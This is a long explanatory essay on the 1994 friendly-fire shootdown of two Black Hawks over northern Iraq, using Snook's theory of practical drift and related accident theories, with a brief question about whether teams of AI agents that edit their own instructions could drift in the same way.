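# Practical drift: how separately adapted procedures led to the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, and whether teams of AI agents would repeat it

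## What happened over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The term "practical drift" comes from *Friendly Fire*, a study of the accident by Scott Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behavior who taught at West Point. Practical drift occurs when people gradually depart from written procedures through small changes that make sense to the people making them. Snook's explanation is relevant to any organization whose parts adjust their own ways of working but still have to rely on each other.

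### The operation and the people in it

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Kurds of northern Iraq revolted, and the Iraqi army crushed the revolt. More than half a million people fled, according to Eflein's legal analysis of the accident, *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council demanded an end to the repression, and the United States and 12 other countries began a relief effort called Operation Provide Comfort. American, British, French and Turkish aircraft closed the airspace north of the 36th parallel to Iraqi aircraft. Military documents call this no-fly zone the tactical area of responsibility. It contained a smaller security zone for the Kurds, which no Iraqi forces could enter.

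*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, is the best public check on the military's account of the accident. It drew on interviews with more than 160 people. According to the report, an Army helicopter detachment at Diyarbakir, in Turkey, flew people and supplies for the Military Coordination Center, a liaison post at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. The F-15 pilots flew from Incirlik, a larger base in Turkey. They entered the zone before the other flights each day to "sanitize" it, which meant searching it for hostile aircraft. Captain Eric Wickson led the two F-15s on 14 April. His wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, outranked him and commanded the squadron.

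The third party was the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that circled over Turkey just north of the zone, tracking and directing coalition flights. The enroute controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another controller handled aircraft inside it. A senior director supervised both, and a mission crew commander was responsible for the whole crew. Eflein notes that this crew had arrived three days earlier and was on its first mission in the region. Its commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified under Air Force rules.

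The Combined Task Force at Incirlik, under American and Turkish co-commanders, was above all of them. The director of operations of its air component published the Airspace Control Order, the rulebook for every aircrew, and a daily Air Tasking Order listed each day's flights. He supervised those flights through a mission director on the ground and an officer aboard the AWACS, called the Airborne Command Element, who served as his "eyes and ears". The air component had operational control of the fighters and the AWACS. It had only tactical control of the Army helicopters, meaning it could direct their movements, but on paper one headquarters still directed every aircraft in the accident.

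### How IFF works

Pilots can rarely identify an aircraft 40 miles away by sight, so they use a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF). One aircraft sends a query, a transponder on the other sends back a code, and a valid code appears on the first pilot's display.

The F-15s could query another aircraft's transponder in four modes. Mode I carried one of 32 general codes, and Operation Provide Comfort used different ones inside and outside the no-fly zone. Mode II carried one of 4,096 codes, specific to a single aircraft. Mode III, which civilian aircraft also answer, had no use in the zone. Mode IV was secure because both aircraft needed compatible codes in their cryptographic equipment, so a reply was strong evidence that an aircraft was friendly. The absence of a reply was weaker evidence of an Iraqi helicopter than it seemed, because a friendly one would also fail to reply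 if its transponder was faulty or a mountain blocked the signal.

### The morning

GAO gives no clock times, so the local times here are Eflein's with three hours added, because Eflein's are apparently in universal time. The AWACS left Incirlik at 7:36, and two Black Hawks took off from Diyarbakir at 8:22. The crews reported crossing into Iraq at 9:21, or 9:12 by Eflein's timeline, and landed at Zakhu about six minutes later. They kept the Mode I code for flying outside the zone and stayed on the enroute radio frequency, as helicopter crews customarily did, and nobody on the AWACS told them to change either.

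At Zakhu the helicopters picked up American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. The trip was to introduce the center's new commander to Kurdish and United Nations representatives in two towns, which would take the helicopters deeper into the zone than usual. They left for the first town, Irbil, at 9:54 and radioed their destination to the enroute controller, who restarted their track on his display. The AWACS crew therefore knew that two friendly helicopters were in the zone while the F-15s, which had taken off at 9:35, were still on their way.

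At 10:12 the helicopters entered mountainous terrain, and their radar and IFF returns faded from the AWACS displays. According to *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, the computer kept moving the helicopters' tracks at their last known speed and heading, but without the letter H that marked them as helicopters. An air surveillance officer sent an alert to the senior director's screen, where it blinked for a minute and vanished. At 10:21 the zone controller, believing the helicopters had landed again, got the senior director's approval to remove their symbols.

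By then the fighters had arrived. At 10:15 Wickson had asked the Airborne Command Element whether it had anything to pass on, and was told no. At 10:20 he reported on the zone's own frequency that he was entering Iraq, but the helicopters were not using that frequency. Neither fighter pilot knew that any Black Hawks were in the area.

Two minutes later Wickson's radar picked up a low, slow contact about 40 miles away. He reported the position, and the zone controller answered "clean there", meaning that his own scope showed nothing at that spot. Wickson queried the contact in Mode I and got no response. Leveson and colleagues write that when he tried Mode IV, the friendly symbol appeared for about a second and then disappeared for the remaining four or five. GAO found that Wickson reported a positive Mode IV response on the day of the accident, but nine days later told investigators that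 it had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system. May tried Mode IV once and got no response.

At 10:25, Wickson, now about 20 miles away, reported the contact again. This time the controller said "hits there," meaning that he had a radar return at that location. Eflein points to evidence that the controller may have had friendly IFF returns on his scope, which he should have reported as "paints there." The AWACS recording fits that reading. Friendly returns from the helicopters began about seven minutes before the shootdown, grew more frequent over the next three minutes and were then continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

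Wickson flew down past the first helicopter at about 450 knots, by his own report 500 feet above it and 1,000 feet to its left, while it followed a valley at no more than 200 feet above the ground. He told GAO that he looked for "between 3 and 4 seconds", long enough to travel roughly half a mile at that speed. He mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on their sides, about where a Hind carries its weapons, and none of the training pictures the pilots had studied showed a Black Hawk with those tanks. He saw no Iraqi flag. He checked the silhouettes in a book of aircraft pictures he carried, then called out two Hinds and asked May to confirm.

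May's pass was more distant and gave him "between 2 and 3 seconds". He radioed "tally two", which Wickson understood as two Hinds. May later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. At about the same moment the zone controller said "copy Hinds", which only acknowledged Wickson's call but could easily have sounded like agreement. Leveson and colleagues trace part of the confusion to a policy of minimizing radio talk, which made people reluctant to clarify ambiguous phrases. Neither pilot made a second pass, though May told GAO that in hindsight they should have.

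At about 10:29 Wickson announced that the fighters were "engaged". At 10:30 he tried one last IFF query, got no answer, and fired a radar-guided missile at the rear helicopter from about four nautical miles away. The missile hit seven seconds later. On Wickson's instruction, May destroyed the other helicopter with a heat-seeking missile fired from about 9,000 feet away. Eight minutes had passed since the first radar contact. Bellamy (1994), in *Human error blamed in US helicopter disaster*, listed the dead as 15 Americans, five Kurds, three Turks, two Britons and one Frenchman.

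In those eight minutes, nobody aboard the AWACS told the fighter pilots about the helicopters. Four crew members, including both controllers, had access to data showing friendly aircraft near the reported contacts, but the official inquiry found no evidence that any of them recognized it. The Airborne Command Element knew about the intercept and had the authority to stop it. He testified that he was weighing the chance of an Iraqi trap, that he did not think the pilots had committed to an attack, and that he was surprised by how fast it happened. The crew's silence was not entirely unusual, because AWACS crews did not routinely monitor Black Hawk flights or tell other aircraft about them.

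### What the inquiry concluded

The Secretary of Defense ordered an investigation the same day. An Aircraft Accident Investigation Board under Major General James Andrus took testimony from 137 witnesses and reported on 27 May. Andrus's opinion, which GAO reprinted as an appendix, attributed the shootdown to "a chain of events" that began with the task force's failure to give its component organizations clear guidance. The organizations misunderstood their responsibilities as a result, and nobody fully integrated the Army's helicopter flights with the other air operations. The AWACS crew's mistakes followed, and the chain ended with Wickson's misidentification of the helicopters and May's failure to say that he had not identified them himself.

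GAO accepted the chain but found errors in the account of it, including one that matters for any theory about mismatched procedures. Andrus had concluded that the F-15s got no Mode I reply because the Black Hawks were sending the wrong Mode I code. A later Air Force analysis of the settings Wickson said he had used found that, on some of his attempts, the F-15 should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. (Leveson and colleagues report this as a finding about Mode IV; GAO's text concerns Modes I and II.) The codes did differ, but that alone cannot explain the missing reply. Nor did anyone establish why Mode IV failed. Andrus listed possible causes, including a wrong setting in the fighters, two transponders garbling each other's signals at close range, and the terrain. The Army's commander in Europe objected to another item on the list, that the helicopters' codes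 might have been loaded incorrectly, because nothing in the Board's report supported it.

Official assessments differed somewhat on how deep the problems went. In September 1994, an Air Force task force concluded that the accident did not point to a larger Air Force problem. It identified two breakdowns in crew performance. The AWACS crew had not given an accurate picture of the airspace, and the pilots had misidentified their target. An official at Air Combat Command put the number of separate mistakes at over 130.

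Military investigators examined the conduct of 14 officers. Only Captain Jim Wang, the senior director on the AWACS, stood trial, and the court-martial acquitted him. The Air Force charged May with dereliction of duty and negligent homicide but later dropped the charges. Both pilots received letters of reprimand. Across the group, one officer received nonjudicial punishment, nine received administrative letters of varying severity, and three received nothing. In August 1995, days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force chief of staff also disqualified both pilots from aviation service for three years and three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

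Snook set out to explain this outcome. After almost two years of investigation with virtually unlimited resources, "no culprit emerged". The crews were trained professionals, the day was clear, and most of the equipment had worked, so the accident had no obvious cause. Snook concluded that the people involved had behaved about as theories of individuals, groups and organizations would predict, and he called the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". A normal accident is one that the structure of a system makes likely sooner or later, without any unusual failure. Several officers close to the events, however, told GAO that poor discipline among the F-15 pilots was to blame.

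### Procedure, practice and coupling

Snook's theory follows a rule through four stages, from its writing to its failure, and uses a few terms that a restaurant can illustrate. The restaurant's manual tells waiters to write out every order in full. This is the procedure, the steps as officially written. On busy nights the waiters write "F" for the fish. This is the practice, the steps as people actually carry them out. The abbreviation is a local adaptation, a change that one group makes to suit its own work. The slip that waiters pass to the cooks is an interface, a point where two groups depend on each other. If the cooks have started to read "F" as fries, the problem will show up there. Over northern Iraq the interfaces included a radio frequency, a Mode I code and the daily list of flights.

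How soon the trouble shows depends on coupling, the degree to which one group's actions immediately affect another's. In loose coupling, the immediate effect is small. A pastry cook who bakes in the early morning can rearrange her routine, and the waiters may not notice for weeks. The organizational theorist Karl Weick did much to develop this idea. In tight coupling, one group's action affects another at once and leaves little time to correct a mismatch, as when a waiter and a cook are working through the same dinner order. The sociologist Charles Perrow made tight coupling central to his account of accidents in *Normal Accidents*, the book that Snook's phrase draws on. The same two groups can move between loose and tight coupling. A helicopter crew's choice of radio frequency, which made little difference to a fighter pilot on most days, mattered a great deal for eight minutes on 14 April.

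Teams of AI agents now work in similar arrangements. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent team is a set of agents that share a task or depend on one another's work. Many agents also save instructions to reread in later tasks, in the form of notes, skill files (short guides to one kind of job) or workflows that they write or edit. An agent that revises these instructions after each job is adapting locally, much as the waiters did. The question is whether a team in which every agent does this would end up where the helicopter and fighter crews did, with instructions that work for each agent alone but fail when one has to rely on another.

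## Snook's theory: four stages from written rule to failure

Snook defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He uses a two-by-two matrix to explain why drift happens and why it can end in an accident instead of a better way of working. An organization passes through the matrix's four cells in order. James Leemann's 2011 column in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, summarizes the matrix with page references to Snook's book. Bisbey's 2014 psychology thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, goes through the same stages and connects them to research on how teams adapt.

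### Coupling, rules and tasks

One axis of the matrix is coupling, which can be loose or tight. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a page from an online course on industrial risk, quotes a definition by Weick in which loosely coupled parts affect each other suddenly rather than continuously, so a long quiet period is a poor guide to what will happen next.

The other axis is the logic of action, Snook's term for the scripts and norms that guide people at a given moment. This logic can be rule-based, where people do what the procedure requires, or task-based, where they do what gets the job done. The same person uses both. For example, a waiter may follow the manual while the owner is watching and otherwise go by what the diners need.

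Together the axes give four stages, which Snook named designed, engineered, applied and failed.

| Stage | Coupling | What guides people | Stable? | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight, or so the rule writers assume | The rule | Yes | Work begins, and most days turn out to be loosely coupled |
| Engineered | Loose | The rule | No | People adapt their practice to the work |
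| Applied | Loose | The task | Yes | A rare event makes the units depend on each other |
| Failed | Tight | The task | No | Managers rewrite the rules after an accident |

A stage is stable when the logic suits the coupling. Rules suit tight coupling because units have no time to find out what the others are doing and need to know in advance. Attention to the task suits loose coupling because the people doing the work know it best, and their mistakes mostly affect only them. An organization can remain in a stable stage for years. The applied stage is stable, but it is also the one in which the danger builds up.

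People change their behavior in only two of the four moves, when they start to adapt the rules and when managers rewrite the rules after an accident. In the other two, the situation changes. An organization can therefore go from the applied stage to the failed stage without anyone changing their behavior. This may partly explain why investigators of the shootdown had such trouble finding a culprit.

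### Why rules for the worst day are a burden on other days

The designed stage exists mainly on paper. ISHN illustrates it with a safety manager who has to write a company's new safety system. She assumes that a decision in one department will directly affect the others and that employees will follow the system. She also knows that after a serious accident, people will look for a badly written procedure and whoever wrote it. So she imagines the worst case and writes rules to prevent it.

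This is a reasonable way to write any single rule. But the writer doesn't have to do the daily work the rule requires, and she may well face consequences for leaving it out, so she has an incentive to add steps. Bisbey notes that in organizations where mistakes can kill, rule writers also interlock the procedures of different teams, so that one team's step can catch another team's error. These safeguards work only if all of the teams carry out their steps.

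The organization enters the engineered stage when work begins. Suppose the restaurant's manual requires waiters to read every order aloud to a cook, who repeats it back, because one misheard order could put nuts in front of a diner with an allergy. The rule may save a life when such a diner comes in. On other nights the coupling is loose, but the waiters still follow a rule meant for tight coupling. It takes 20 seconds an order, or more than half an hour for 100 orders, and nobody can point to anything it has prevented.

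In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial risk for decades, doubted that workers could follow most rules exactly even if they wanted to. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, he pointed out, whereas the worker has several going at once. Researchers had found that even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modified their instructions. His best evidence is that civil servants can strike simply by working according to the rules. If following every rule is enough to disrupt an office, its staff must normally depart from some of them.

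In the engineered stage, employees follow the rules at first to avoid punishment, according to ISHN. Inexperience probably matters too, since new staff cannot yet tell which steps they could skip. With experience they notice the unnecessary steps, and they increasingly have to choose between following the procedure and getting the work done. When they are unsure, they don't look in the manual but ask a colleague, who describes the usual practice.

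It is less clear that every organization goes through this stage. *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005), an Air Force officer's doctoral dissertation, says only that units newly assigned to Operation Provide Comfort "probably" followed the written procedures strictly. A unit that arrives after others have adapted could learn the adapted practice from the start. The rest of the theory would still hold if some units never followed the written procedures strictly, because it requires only a gap between procedure and practice.

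### How adapted practice takes over

By the applied stage, the shortcuts have become the normal way to work, and newcomers learn them as the rules. Nothing pushes people to change back. The adapted practice suits the work and takes less effort, and each day without an incident makes it harder to argue that the old steps matter. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Snook as saying that such behavior becomes "legitimized through unremarkable repetition".

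Many of these adaptations are improvements. Kometer describes one from the war in Afghanistan that began in 2001, where American special operations troops on the ground directed aircraft to their targets. The standard briefing for this had nine lines, but the troops usually skipped the first three, which gave the pilot a starting point, a heading and a distance to the target. They skipped them because most of the aircraft carried satellite-guided bombs, so the pilots needed the target's coordinates and did not have to see it. The sky was also rarely crowded enough to need traffic control, and the targets were often far from friendly troops. Nobody wrote a new standard procedure, so Kometer counts the change as drift. He also credits it with helping local forces overthrow the Taliban quickly.

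Cases like this are the basis of a common objection to the idea. *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that as many departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. Investigators find the ones before accidents because that is where they look. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, goes further and argues that variation in people's work is normally "a drift to success", as they learn to handle uncertainty. Snook himself titled a section of his last chapter "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?"

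The objection is a good one against the view that every departure from procedure is a step toward disaster. It is weaker against Snook's matrix, in which adaptations work well as long as coupling stays loose. The Afghan shortcut made sense in a nearly empty sky, but its success there could not show whether it would still make sense in a crowded one.

### What a run of uneventful days is worth

People in the applied stage have evidence that their practice is safe, because nothing has gone wrong. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker explains why they are likely to give this evidence too much weight. The benefit of a shortcut, such as an early arrival, is immediate and easy to measure. Any loss of safety is hard to measure, and a safe landing makes the decision look safe. He concludes that past success does not prove safety.

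A long record without accidents does not prove that an organization is safe. Suppose that the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 each day and that the days are independent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Iraq. The chance of going 1,000 days without an accident is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so more than a third of organizations with this level of risk would have a perfect record after almost three years. Operation Provide Comfort was about three years old when the F-15s shot down the helicopters.

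Suppose an organization has gone 1,000 days without an accident. The 95% upper bound on its daily risk is the risk at which a run this good would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives a daily risk, p, of about 3 in 1,000. At that level, the chance of at least one accident in the next 365 days is 1 − 0.997^365, or about 67%. The accident-free record doesn't rule out a risk this high, though it doesn't make it likely.

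This calculation treats the risk as constant, so it understates the current risk if units' practices are moving apart. If the risk climbs steadily from zero to 2 in 1,000 over the 1,000 days, the average is still 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a clean record is still about 37%, because the early days, when everyone followed the procedure, offset the riskier later ones. But the organization now faces twice the average risk. Even if the risk rises no further, the chance of an accident within the next year is 52%, compared with 31% if the risk had been 1 in 1,000 throughout.

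Most days also don't test whether two units' practices fit together, because a mismatch can cause harm only on a day when the units need each other. If they need each other on 1 day in 100, then 1,000 uneventful days contain about 10 tests, but someone who counts days will feel that the practice has passed 1,000. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per test, again at the 95% level.

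### Why each unit expects the others to follow the rule

The applied stage ends when a rare event suddenly makes the units depend on each other, so each unit has to act on what it believes the others are doing. ISHN reports Snook's observation that people in the applied stage assume everyone outside their own group still follows the original rules, even though they know they rarely follow the rules themselves.

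A unit can arrive at this belief honestly. Its members see their own practice every day, but they seldom see anyone else's because the units are loosely coupled. The fullest description they have of what the others do is the written procedure. They also know that their own shortcuts come from the details of their work, and they have no particular reason to think that people with different work take shortcuts too. Bisbey adds that teams that adapt their practice fail to tell the rest of the organization, so people end up with different ideas of how the work is done while each believes that the others share theirs.

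The belief becomes less reliable as the number of teams grows. In another invented example, five teams share a step, such as changing to a common radio frequency, and each has an 80% chance of still carrying it out. If the chances are independent, all five carry it out only 33% of the time (0.8^5). A team that follows the rule and expects the other four to do the same is right 41% of the time. An inspector who visited the teams one at a time might find little to worry about, because each looks fairly disciplined on its own. In practice, the chances may not be independent. Teams with the same training may all drop the step together, and if they all replace it with the same thing, their practices will still be compatible.

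Kometer gives an example of coupling that tightened after a period of adaptation. In March 2002, during Operation Anaconda, the forces in Afghanistan went from scattered engagements to a concentrated battle, with many aircraft overhead and large numbers of friendly troops close to the enemy. The crew of a gunship, an aircraft armed to support troops on the ground, joined the search for a man who had fallen from a helicopter on Takur Ghar, a mountain. The crew reported to one special operations headquarters but was flying a mission for another. A third headquarters, which the crew did not know, cleared it to fire on the landing zone when the crew could not tell friendly troops from enemy ones, and the crew refused. The crew then tried to warn two rescue helicopters away from the landing zone but could not get through, and the enemy shot one of them down. Meanwhile, an AWACS crew, apparently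 unaware of the rescue, kept trying to move the gunship away so that bombers could hit a target chosen in advance.

Kometer treats this as a near-accident to which drift and a complicated command structure both contributed. He admits that nobody can know whether standard procedures would have prevented the confusion. Much of the confusion was about who was in charge, which has little to do with three missing lines in a briefing. The episode gives less support to the claim that earlier shortcuts caused the trouble than to the claim that coupling can tighten within hours, and that people then discover how little they know about each other's arrangements.

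### How new rules restart the cycle

The failed stage does not last long, because managers need to show that the accident will not happen again, and investigators can usually give them something to fix. Rasmussen observed that it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice. The accident then looks like disobedience, and the obvious response is to enforce the rule and add more rules.

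In Snook's matrix, this puts the organization back in the designed stage, with tighter rules than before. Managers have just seen the worst case, so they write for it, and the new procedure fits ordinary days even less well than the old one. ISHN quotes Snook's warning that "the tighter the rules, the greater the potential for sizable practical drift". People follow the new rules while the accident is fresh in their minds, notice again that most steps make no difference on most days, and adapt. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, procedures often become too long because organizations add a check after each incident, and the problem is worse when nobody explains to front-line staff what the check is for.

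Kometer mentions a similar account of large power cuts. Electricity companies save money by putting more power through their existing lines until the grid fails. Angry customers then force them to make improvements, which make the grid safer for a time, but the pressure to save money builds up again. Snook's theory is more pessimistic because the correction itself helps drive the next cycle.

That is also the part of the theory that the shootdown supports least. A single accident can show an organization going through the stages once, at most. To show that tighter rules lead to more drift, a study would have to follow an organization through at least two rounds, or compare organizations that responded to accidents in different ways. The claim also depends on which rules the managers write. A new rule that takes 2 seconds to follow, or that replaces two old ones, might not widen the gap.

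### Four related theories

Practical drift is one of several theories about how competent organizations end up in disasters, and writers often confuse them. The theories differ on what causes practice to depart from the standard and on whether anyone can see that it has. People most often confuse Snook's theory with the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) cover Vaughan's theory in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*.

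| Theory | What causes the change | Who sees a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Practical drift (Snook) | Written rules that do not fit ordinary work | Each unit sees its own but not the others' |
| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Repeated success despite a known problem, under pressure to produce | The people responsible, who come to accept it |
| Migration toward the safety boundary (Rasmussen) | Pressure to save money and effort | Each decision maker sees a small part |
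| Drift into failure (Dekker) | Scarcity and competition | Often nobody, because the standard moves too |
| Normal accidents (Perrow) | No change is necessary, since complexity and tight coupling are enough | There may be no deviation to see |

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept departures from a standard as normal. At NASA the departure was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Sedlar and colleagues, engineers had found erosion of the main seals on 14 of the previous 24 missions. NASA classed the seals as parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. This classification should have held up launches, but managers repeatedly waived the restriction because earlier flights had come back safely. The night before the launch in January 1986, the forecast was about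 −1°C, and engineers had too little data to know whether the seals would work below 12°C. Managers asked the engineers for evidence that the launch was dangerous, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

So the problem was in NASA's files, where an outsider could have found it, and the people with authority over it had discussed it many times. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) even say, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, that normalization works by following rules rather than by breaking them. A waiver is an official procedure. In a case of practical drift, there may be no file that records the danger, because it comes from combining two practices and no one person knows both. The two terms are less distinct in use, however. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers on normalization of deviance and report that the people who deviate often seem largely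 unaware of it, which is closer to Snook's account than to Vaughan's account of the engineers.

Rasmussen started from the pressures on people at work. They have some freedom in how they do a job and keep trying small variations. Managers push them toward efficiency, and they prefer less effort. Over time these pressures move the work toward the boundary of safe performance, which nobody can see clearly until they have crossed it. He applied this to the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had made decisions about truck loads, passenger numbers, schedules and using the ship on another route. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could judge how far the remaining safeguards depended on what the others had decided.

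This is very close to Snook's account, which also has separate decision makers with partial views, but the two differ on motive. Rasmussen's account depends on steady pressure in one direction, and he had in mind companies in a competitive market. Operation Provide Comfort had no competitors. Its crews could still have preferred the easier way, so his gradient toward least effort may apply to them, but Snook's account does not depend even on that, because a conscientious crew might drop a step that gets in the way of the mission.

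Dekker adopted Rasmussen's emphasis on scarcity and competition and added that the written standard can drift too. His example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000. Part of its tail was moved by a nut that travelled up and down a large screw, and the thread inside the nut had worn away. When the manufacturer launched the aircraft's predecessor in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours. It rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994, and in 1996 it became eight months, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear grew in a similar way, to about 9,550 hours. Each extension made sense to the people who decided on it, who compared it with the previous interval, not the original one. Dekker stresses that nobody broke a rule. Committees that included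 the airlines, the manufacturer and the regulator helped set the maintenance standards.

Much of this change was in the written procedure itself, so comparing practice with procedure, the natural way to look for practical drift, would have missed it. A mechanic who greased the screw on schedule in 1999 was following the current procedure exactly. To see how far that procedure had moved from the original, somebody would have had to check more than 30 years of revisions.

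Perrow's theory explains accidents without drift. As Kometer summarizes it, some systems have parts that interact in ways nobody can anticipate, and are also so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Eventually, several small failures will combine into what Perrow calls a system accident. This could happen in a plant's first week, with every operator following every rule. In Kometer's reading, Snook turned Perrow's fixed properties into variables. Coupling can be loose for years and tight for 8 minutes, and people's attention to rules rises and falls with it. This change makes the theory more hopeful, because it suggests to Bisbey that managers could design procedures to fit changing conditions instead of accepting that accidents are inevitable. It also makes the theory easier to fit to any accident after the fact, because coupling always looks tight in the minutes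 before a disaster.

More than one of these theories can be true of the same accident, but the evidence for each is different. The best evidence for normalization of deviance would be a record of somebody noticing the problem and accepting it, and the best evidence for Dekker's kind of drift would be a series of official revisions. Snook's theory applies only if at least two units had practices that each worked well enough on their own but did not fit together at a point where they had to.

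## How the units' procedures stopped fitting together

The Army helicopters and the Air Force fighters depended on each other at six interfaces: the order in which aircraft entered the no-fly zone, the radio frequency, the IFF code, the handover between AWACS controllers, the daily flight details, and a staff job that linked the two services. By April 1994 their arrangements no longer matched at any of the six. In *A Friendly Fire Accident*, a longer analysis of the shootdown, Leveson (2011) calls this asynchronous evolution, meaning that one part of a system changes while the parts that depend on it stay the same. The term is broader than practical drift, because a new radio or a new written rule can make two units' procedures incompatible as a shortcut can, and all three played a part over northern Iraq.

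### Entering before the fighters

The Airspace Control Order barred every aircraft from the zone until fighters with suitable radars had searched it, but the Army helicopters did not wait for that search. They usually flew to the liaison post at Zakhu, just inside the border. The fighters flew in a window of six to eight hours, which planners moved around at random so that Iraq could not predict it. Waiting for the fighters would have meant rescheduling supply runs each time the window moved. Until September 1993, the helicopters flew whenever the post needed them, sometimes on days when no other coalition aircraft were flying.

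That month, the Combined Task Force issued a policy letter that required AWACS coverage for Black Hawk flights outside the Kurdish security zone. The task force's commander testified that in November he told the detachment not to fly at all without AWACS coverage. Eflein quotes him as saying, "I didn't address fighter coverage."

Leveson calls the helicopters' early entry an official exception to the rule that fighters go first, and writes that somebody had told the pilots the rule did not apply to them. In the Eflein testimony, however, two members of the detachment, including its operations officer, said they had not known of any such requirement. Either way, the crews thought they were complying. They understood the rule to require AWACS coverage, and on the evening of 13 April the Army commander at Zakhu asked to make the next day's trip without it. Headquarters said no, and the crews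 flew with coverage.

The senior director, the enroute controller and the Airborne Command Element also believed that the rule did not cover helicopters, but the F-15 pilots still followed the written order. Wickson testified that he expected to see no friendly aircraft, because the order said the fighters would be "the first ones in". The rule was meant to protect coalition aircraft, but it gave him a reason to think that a helicopter in the zone was not friendly.

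### The radio frequency

The order also required every aircraft in the zone to use the zone's own frequency. The helicopter crews stayed on the enroute frequency, and four of the detachment's pilots, including two instructors, testified that this was their standard procedure. According to Eflein, the rule had lapsed over time. Most trips ended at Zakhu, so the crews had got used to the rules for flying outside the zone, and neither they nor the AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had to switch frequencies.

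A book by Piper, the mother of one of the officers killed, gives another account, in which someone decided that the helicopters should stay on the enroute frequency. Piper attended the public hearings and the trial. According to her, the task force's commander testified that someone had briefed him on the arrangement as a safety measure. Leveson follows her account on this point.

The Black Hawks stayed on the enroute frequency because of their radios. The F-15s carried HAVE QUICK II radios, which defeat jamming by changing frequency many times a second. One of the two Black Hawks had an older version that could not work with them. The other had the right radio, but the air component refused to supply the codes to synchronize it because not all of the Army's helicopters could use them. Even with the codes, that crew would have had trouble talking to the other helicopter. On the enroute frequency,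 a controller would presumably at least hear them both.

The F-15s could also switch their radios to an ordinary mode. The Airspace Control Order required the pilots to do this whenever certain aircraft without the new radios were in the zone, but the Black Hawk was not on the list of those aircraft. So the task force had separate procedures for handling old radios, one for the helicopters and one for the fighters, and had not coordinated them.

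Leveson notes that none of the Accident Board, GAO and Snook mention the commander's testimony. The claim therefore rests on one secondhand report of a statement by an officer who was under investigation. The pilots' phrase "standard procedure" could describe either an instruction or a habit. If Piper is right, though, readers of the official reports would mistake an instruction for a bad habit.

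The helicopters' choice of frequency on 14 April determined which controller heard them, although their radios could not have connected with the fighters' either way. The zone controller was monitoring a frequency that ordinary radios could use. If the crews had switched to it, he would probably have heard them report that they were leaving for Irbil, about half an hour before he told the fighters that his scope was clean.

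### Two versions of the daily order

The helicopter crews sent the wrong IFF code because they were following the orders they had. About two years before the shootdown, somebody on the air component's staff changed the rule for Mode I. Until then, every aircraft had sent the same code everywhere. Under the new rule, aircraft had to switch codes when they entered the zone, which on 14 April meant changing from 42 to 52. Nobody could later recall exactly how or why the rule had changed.

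The staff announced the new rule through the daily Air Tasking Order, which existed in two versions. A messenger delivered printed copies to the units at Incirlik, and a communications center transmitted the order electronically to the helicopter detachment at Diyarbakir. Leveson, drawing on Snook, writes that the two versions were identical except that the Army's did not mention the second Mode I code. For at least two years, then, the helicopter crews could follow their daily order exactly and still send the wrong code. An inspector who compared the crews' practice with their written instructions would have found nothing wrong, and would have needed both versions of the order to see the problem.

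The AWACS crews were in a better position to notice. Controllers acknowledged that the helicopters had been sending the wrong code for months. At the senior director's court-martial, witnesses gave three reasons for not correcting it: the policy of minimizing radio talk, a belief that the pilots should know what they were doing, and pilots' dislike of being told what to do. Leveson does not find these convincing, because in several months somebody could have raised the matter without a radio call in flight. According to the investigation that Eflein quotes, the senior director did not know whether the helicopters' code was supposed to change, and this simpler explanation may account for part of the failure to correct it.

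The crew had even adapted to the wrong code. According to the timeline in the Board's report, the senior director's display would show an H whenever the AWACS detected code 42 from the helicopters. This helped the crew recognize the flight, although they should have taken the code as a sign that something was wrong.

It is much less clear that the wrong code affected the encounter. GAO found that it does not by itself explain the missing Mode I reply. It also cannot explain the missing Mode IV reply, because the Mode IV code was the same inside and outside the zone.

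Tests did not show why Mode IV failed. A few days after the accident, Wickson's equipment worked normally. May's could not display the Mode IV signals from the test set, but laboratories that later took the equipment apart reported no problem that would have affected its performance. Re-enactments with the same F-15s and other Black Hawks did not explain the failure. The wrong Mode I code was a mismatch whose history can be traced, but it may not have contributed to the deaths.

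### The handover between controllers

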